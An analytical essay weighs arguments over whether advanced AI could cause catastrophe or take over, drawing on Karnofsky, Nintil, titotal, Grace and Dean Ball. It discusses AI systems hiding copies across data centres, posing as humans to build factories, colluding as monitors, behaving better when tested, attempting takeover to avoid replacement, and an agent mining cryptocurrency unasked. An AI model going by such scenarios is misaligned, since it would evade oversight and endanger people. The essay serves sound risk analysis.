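The period in the history of atomic energy most like the AI dispute is the years before 1939, when critics had refuted many methods and nobody had recognised the one that would work. Critics who refute one pathway to AI catastrophe after another are in a similar position, since other people, and increasingly AI systems, can keep searching for one that works. Someone who has worked for years with today's software might also misjudge a superintelligence as badly as Leahy misjudged the bomb. That comparison holds only if a superintelligence would differ from today's software as much as fission differs from chemical explosives, which is part of what critics dispute.

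The comparison with nuclear physics is weakest where critics need to calculate a margin of safety. Physicists used tested theories of how nuclei react and how hot gas loses energy to show that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a tested theory of how much power a given amount of intelligence provides, so neither critics nor people who fear a catastrophe can calculate whether a superintelligence would succeed in causing one or how far short it would fall.

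There is also no record of past events to use instead, like those doctors have for pandemics and astronomers for asteroids. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rise of human beings, which went badly for many other species. That is only one case, and people also had the advantages of hands, language and large numbers. There are no natural experiments for things that have never existed in nature, such as mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

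Most of these dangers also involved no opponent. Nobody was searching for a nuclear reaction that physicists had left out of their calculations, and asteroids don't change course when astronomers find them. An intelligent attacker would look for whatever the defenders had overlooked. Software security is the closest match because it does involve such attackers. They keep finding new ways in, but defenders respond, and no attack so far has come close to a catastrophe.

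The people who warned about the atomic bomb could also be much more specific than those who warn about AI. Nielsen points out that Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would cause an explosion, and he agrees it is reasonable to ask for a detailed argument about AI. Physicists could also check the crucial claim cheaply, and they had counted the neutrons from fission within about four months of its discovery. But nobody could have given Roosevelt those details before fission was discovered in December 1938, less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

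## Testing whether a workable ability would be enough for catastrophe

Even if a pathway is physically possible and someone follows it, the result can fall far short of a catastrophe. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world. It had more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, and it made chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, although Nielsen cites a historian who writes that police raids found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million.

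A figure like four million comes from counting lethal doses as if each one would reach a different person, but in a real attack most of the gas drifts away. Even four million deaths would be at most a fiftieth of the hundreds of millions needed for a catastrophe.

### Four questions to ask about a pathway

We can judge whether a pathway would be enough for catastrophe by asking how many people it could harm, what resources it needs, who would notice it in time, and what defenders with similar AI systems could do about it.

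The number of people harmed depends mostly on whether the thing causing the harm copies itself, as a contagious disease does. Because sarin can't copy itself, the Aum Shinrikyo cult would have had to deliver it to every victim.

The resources include people as well as money and machines. If an AI system needs a thousand paid helpers, any of them might ask questions, make mistakes or go to the police.

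Noticing an attack helps only if people notice it early and act. The Japanese police raided the cult's buildings only after it had killed people by releasing sarin on the Tokyo subway.

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, points out that a future attacker should be compared with defenders who have the latest AI tools, not with today's defenders. An AI system that made pictures by itself would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. Better tools help defenders only if they use them, though. WannaCry disrupted hospitals even though a fix had been available for two months.

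### Large numbers and small advantages

Some people who fear AI have tried to make their case without assuming that AI has extraordinary abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made one well-known attempt in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. If they were about as numerous as we are and wanted to take power, he writes, we would have "a civilization-level problem".

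Such a population could appear quickly, because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations, and a copy working at human speed needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The computing power used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, close to the number of people in the United States.

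The summary on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, includes the important condition that the AI would have to be "pointed toward that goal". Most of the 300 million copies would presumably be doing whatever their owners were paying for. Grace likewise says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it goes into seizing power. If 1% of the copies were plotting, that would be three million, running on computers that people own and can switch off.

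Nintil's 2022 essay *Set Sail For Fail?* considers an AI with even fewer abilities. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The AI keeps its speed, memory and skill at planning. Nintil compares it to a version of Google whose employees can read each other's thoughts, remember everything they want to and think 100 times faster. Nintil believes this would be enough to threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time".

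In one of Nintil's scenarios, the AI pretends to be a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It hires someone to represent it in person, sets up a company and eventually runs a factory staffed by robots. Nintil acknowledges that employees would talk about how oddly fast the work was going, and that developing good robots would probably take trial and error by experts on site. The AI also couldn't release a plague early on, because that would kill the people it still needed.

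Nintil also doubted that such an AI could hide by copying itself across the internet. GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so a larger system would have to stay in big data centres. Reviewers of the essay replied that developers can shrink models. They also cited a simulation in which training a large model on computers spread across several cities took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. Nintil accepted that this made hiding somewhat more plausible.

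*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 post, says that advanced AI "won't have magic powers" and only needs to make slightly better decisions than people, consistently. It illustrates this with ratings in the video game Dota 2. By the post's estimate, a player who gains 1,500 points triples the odds that their team will win an otherwise even game. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, or eight such steps, so their team's odds are 3^8 (6,561) to 1.

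But a player eight steps above average is much more than slightly better. With a lead of one step, a player's team still loses one game in four. For the argument to work, a small advantage would have to add up over many contests, and whether it does depends on what each side starts with.

### Weapons that a small group could use

An AI system may be able to cause a catastrophe without defeating anyone, by giving a few people a terrible weapon. Nielsen imagines a cult asking an AI system to design a virus, and answers a sceptic's objections one at a time. One objection is that developers will train AI systems to refuse such requests. Nielsen replies that people can cheaply remove this training from downloadable models, and that armies will want systems without it.

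The sceptic also doubts that such a disease is possible. Nielsen replies that some viruses spread very easily and others kill nearly every animal they infect, though he accepts that nobody knows whether one human virus could do both. One of his examples is a strain of myxoma, a rabbit virus. In 1950 Australians released a different strain, which killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. By a common estimate, the country's rabbit population fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years. Milder strains then took over, resistant rabbits bred, and the population partly recovered.

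A human disease that deadly would be far more than enough for a catastrophe, even if it didn't cause extinction. People might survive at a higher rate than rabbits because they have doctors and vaccines. But they also depend on power stations and food deliveries, which would fail if enough workers died or stayed at home.

An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect R others, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections. That is two-thirds if R is 3, and 93% if R is 15, about as contagious as measles. Designing a vaccine quickly is therefore only a small part of the defence, since somebody also has to make it, deliver it and persuade people to take it.

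Mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might be even harder to stop. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. Nobody has made any, and Nielsen reports that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life have explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly given up the work.

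Mirror bacteria could do about as much harm as any other pathway, and defence after a release might be hopeless. But the people with the skills to make them noticed the danger while the project was still far from finished. An AI system that made the work much easier would weaken this protection, because safety would then depend on many more people choosing not to make the bacteria.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

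In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) explains the three parts of this condition. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country to cooperate. And people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

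Bostrom asks us to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases only about as much energy as 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost around $50,000. Small groups lack nuclear weapons mainly because the nuclear material is hard to get, and no law of nature guarantees that every terrible weapon will have a similar obstacle.

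Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who understood chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this danger until they learned the chemistry.

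Nielsen calls the opposite view the friendly world hypothesis. On this view, technology is extremely unlikely to make civilisation's end nearly inevitable, even if policing and international cooperation stay as weak as they are now. He leaves the question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable.

Nielsen used to think that physics and existing technology settled whether a recipe for ruin exists. He now thinks the answer also depends on a population's defenses, since a germ that would start a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another that is immune. Defenders can therefore sometimes eliminate a recipe. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones for this reason, though Nielsen notes that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

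### Why critics expect the machine to lose

titotal, the physicist who doubted the apple and the nanomachines, argues that most advanced AI systems would be fallible and beatable. An AI takeover needs a system that both wants to take over and is able to, and developers will probably produce many that want to before they produce one that can. All complex software has bugs, and all people have mental flaws. Training removes the flaws that affect an AI system's job, but nobody trains it to conquer the world. Bobby Fischer, for example, was a world chess champion who believed absurd conspiracy theories, which did his chess no harm.

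A failed attack would warn everyone. In titotal's example, nearly all AI systems are hostile, but only one in a billion could win. People would see a great many failures first, and after each one they could tighten controls or ban the type of system responsible. But if one hostile system in three could win, the first attack would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding before anyone had been warned. The argument therefore depends on early attackers being weak.

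A reader objected that an AI system clever enough to plan a takeover would also be clever enough to wait until it could succeed. titotal replied that waiting is risky too, because a stronger system with different goals might appear first. A system that expects developers to replace it soon might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail.

titotal also expected advanced AI to be a team of narrow specialists under a manager that might not be very clever, much as a runner, a swimmer and a cyclist together would beat the best triathlete. This prediction has aged less well. General-purpose models now persuade people, attack simulated networks and solve mathematical problems, although no single model leads in everything.

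Grace doubts that greater intelligence brings decisive power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists ever, working on it. By this argument, we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

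Intelligence seems to be a modest advantage among people. Grace cites an estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ. This is weak evidence about AI, since clever people often want things other than money and can't make copies of themselves. She grants that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what society knows and at working together. But they might have no property, vote or wages, and people might not trust them. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but sees no case for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

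She also asks why a side with more intelligence but fewer resources should gain control over time. A simple game helps to answer this. Suppose that the AI systems and humanity share 100 counters, which stand for money, factories, computers and everything else that gives power. The winner of each round takes one counter from the loser, and they play until one side has all 100. If the AI systems start with *a* counters and win each round with probability *p*, and *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, then:

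P(the AI systems take everything) = (1 − r^a) / (1 − r^100)

If *p* is exactly 50%, the chance is simply *a*/100.

| AI's chance of winning each round | Starting with 1 counter | Starting with 10 | Starting with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 51% | 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A slight advantage therefore helps a side a lot if it already has half the counters, but a side that starts with one counter will still probably lose. In the game, people also keep playing as they lose, whereas in reality they could stop, change the rules or switch the other player off. However, people might choose to give AI systems many of the counters because the systems run things well.

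### Ball's four obstacles

The fullest recent criticism is in *2023*, a 2026 essay by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball expects people to build machines smarter than themselves, probably within a decade, but argues that "intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He says a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, wouldn't invent all of modern science because the child would lack the evidence.

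Ball also borrows an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome faster than by letting it run. Ball argues that no intelligence could look at a map of a dry planet's mountains and say exactly where every river and lake will be 50 years after rain begins. He thinks economies, living cells and ecosystems often behave like this too, so people have to learn about them by experiment.

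Some knowledge is also out of reach. Nobody at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced computer chips, knows everything needed to make them. The knowledge is spread among the employees, and much of it is secret or has never been written down.

Ball concludes that an AI system trying to take over the world would need capital and hidden knowledge, would have to deal with systems that are hard to predict, and would keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. He thinks these obstacles together make an existential disaster highly unlikely, even without safeguards built into the AI. But he expects people to misuse AI in ways that "might very well be catastrophic", though he doesn't say how many deaths he means.

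Ball says the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely share his view of the technology. He takes the title of their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, to mean that AI will follow the pattern of earlier inventions such as electricity, which changed the world enormously but gradually enough for people to influence what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will keep adopting AI slowly for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. If so, AI systems would get control of power stations or weapons only after years of smaller failures that people could learn from.

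Some organisations are much less careful. In 2025 xAI released a version of its Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept using Grok afterwards. Grok was a chatbot on a social network and didn't control anything like a power station, so this doesn't refute the prediction. But a pathway might need only one careless organisation with control over something important, however cautious the average one is.

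### Does the conclusion need the claims that critics refute?

Ball's main examples of exaggerated powers are Yudkowsky's claims about general relativity and overnight nanotechnology. People who fear AI can drop both claims and keep their conclusion. A reader of Ball's essay points out that the takeover in "AI 2027" relies on ordinary politics, biological weapons and factory construction. Another reader says that an AI system would only have to seize power as a human dictator does, but more effectively.

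Ball has therefore refuted some routes to catastrophe but not the others. His river example, like the argument from chaos, doesn't rule out the remaining routes, because an attacker doesn't need exact predictions.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball's essay, answers his four obstacles one by one. On capital, it reports that in March 2026 an AI agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency without instructions while researchers linked to Alibaba were training it. Another AI agent, Truth Terminal, built up over a million dollars in cryptocurrency. These cases are evidence that AI systems can get money, but a modern chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars.

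The reply's examples of hidden knowledge leaking are the Manhattan Project, which at least eight Soviet spies penetrated, and TSMC, which in 2025 caught nine engineers who had taken more than 1,000 photographs of secret designs. Secrets clearly do leak, but even with its own physicists, mines and factories as well as spies, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949. That TSMC caught the engineers is also some evidence for Ball's point about oversight.

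The reply's answer on complexity is that an AI system would only have to handle the world better than people do. Its answer on oversight compares humanity to the staff of a prison whose inmate is cleverer than all of them combined. This comparison assumes a machine that surpasses humanity collectively, the higher of the two standards that Internet of Bugs complained about. An argument that starts by giving up extraordinary abilities can therefore easily end up relying on one at the difficult step.

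Critics can also reply that weaker abilities make the plan slower. If a machine could build self-copying weapons overnight, nobody would have time to react. Without such weapons, Nintil's AI has to found a company, hire staff, design robots and build factories. If the chance that someone discovers the plan is 3% each month, the plan has about a 69% chance of staying secret for one year, but only about 16% for five years. Each extra step can also fail for reasons other than discovery.

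One version of the scenario needs no secrecy. One critic of Ball compares AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless now but won't be in a year, and asks readers to imagine a future where AI systems run the armed forces, the laboratories and most jobs. Ball himself imagines an AI system so deeply embedded in American organisations that people can hardly picture life without it. In that future, the AI wouldn't have to overcome his four obstacles, because people would already have given it money, knowledge and authority.

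Ball's opponents and some of his allies agree that one useful threshold is whether AI systems can do every job the economy needs, including building the machines that make advanced chips. The reader who cited "AI 2027" accepts that a takeover is unlikely before AI systems reach that threshold, because they couldn't survive without us. Until they do, an AI system that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill the people who maintain it. The threshold offers no protection against a cult, or against an AI system that doesn't care whether it survives.

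### Attack and defence

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Nielsen warns that the two sides need not be evenly matched, and that simple weapons can be very hard to defend against. Which side AI helps more probably differs from field to field.

In software, defenders can search for flaws before they release a program and send one repair to every user. But they have to find nearly all of the flaws, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw first, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defenders' chance rises to 99.9%, the attacker's chance of finding any falls to about 9%. Equally good AI tools could therefore favour the attacker until defenders can find and fix almost every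 flaw, and then favour the defenders.

Defenders can't repair human bodies so easily, which is a reason to worry more about disease. Nintil thinks it may be more practical to make society tougher, through better security and disease control, than to make every AI system safe. One reviewer replied that this is like dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by raising the barriers along every road. The objection is fair when a few companies build all the cars, but weaker when anyone can build one, because making most of them safe still leaves the rest dangerous.

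Researchers could measure part of this balance. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so the obvious next experiment is to add them, give both sides the same AI model, budget and time, and see how often the attacker wins. A similar experiment in biology would be much harder to run safely.

### The speed of progress

Defenders also need time to put their tools in place. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an organisation that took two years to update its defences would face models able to complete tasks about 34 times longer than before. That wouldn't make the models 34 times more dangerous, but they would be much more capable attackers than those the organisation faced two years earlier.

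People who predict fast progress often expect it to come from AI systems improving themselves. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* describes a thought experiment in which 10,000 copies of an AI system each think ten times faster than a person while everything outside their computers is frozen. In one day they would do about 274 years' worth of thinking, but they couldn't do any experiments. They might make great progress in mathematics and programming but very little in medicine.

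Grace notes that technology already helps to improve technology without causing an explosion, so the existence of a feedback loop does not show how fast it runs. Ball has argued for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once, because they would speed up useful science. But they would also ease the bottleneck he relies on to slow down a hostile AI. We could test who is right about speed by measuring how much faster AI makes whole research projects, including the experiments, instead of how fast it does the thinking.

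### Would AI systems work together?

The population of AI systems that Karnofsky describes would be dangerous only if enough of them cooperated against people. Understanding AI predicts a competitive economy with many AI systems instead of one that takes over the world. titotal thinks hostile systems would often be enemies, since a system whose goal was to fill the universe with paperclips couldn't share it with one whose goal was to fill it with staplers. People could then use some AI systems to watch the others.

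But rivals often cooperate against a common opponent and fight over the winnings later. Copies of one model might not be rivals at all, because they would probably have the same goals and make the same mistakes. This could make monitoring much less reliable. If five independent monitors each miss 10% of attacks, all five will miss only one attack in 100,000. If the monitors are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%, or agree not to report attacks.

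A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* adds that even if the first very capable AI system is safe, every later one must also be safe, or existing systems must be able to stop any that are not. Whether they could depends again on the balance between attack and defence.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 all came from OpenAI, so the attack is poor evidence about cooperation between systems from competing companies. Researchers could test for such cooperation by having one company's model monitor another's and giving the two a chance to make a deal. The tests would have to be hard to recognise, since a model that detected a test might behave better than it would elsewhere.
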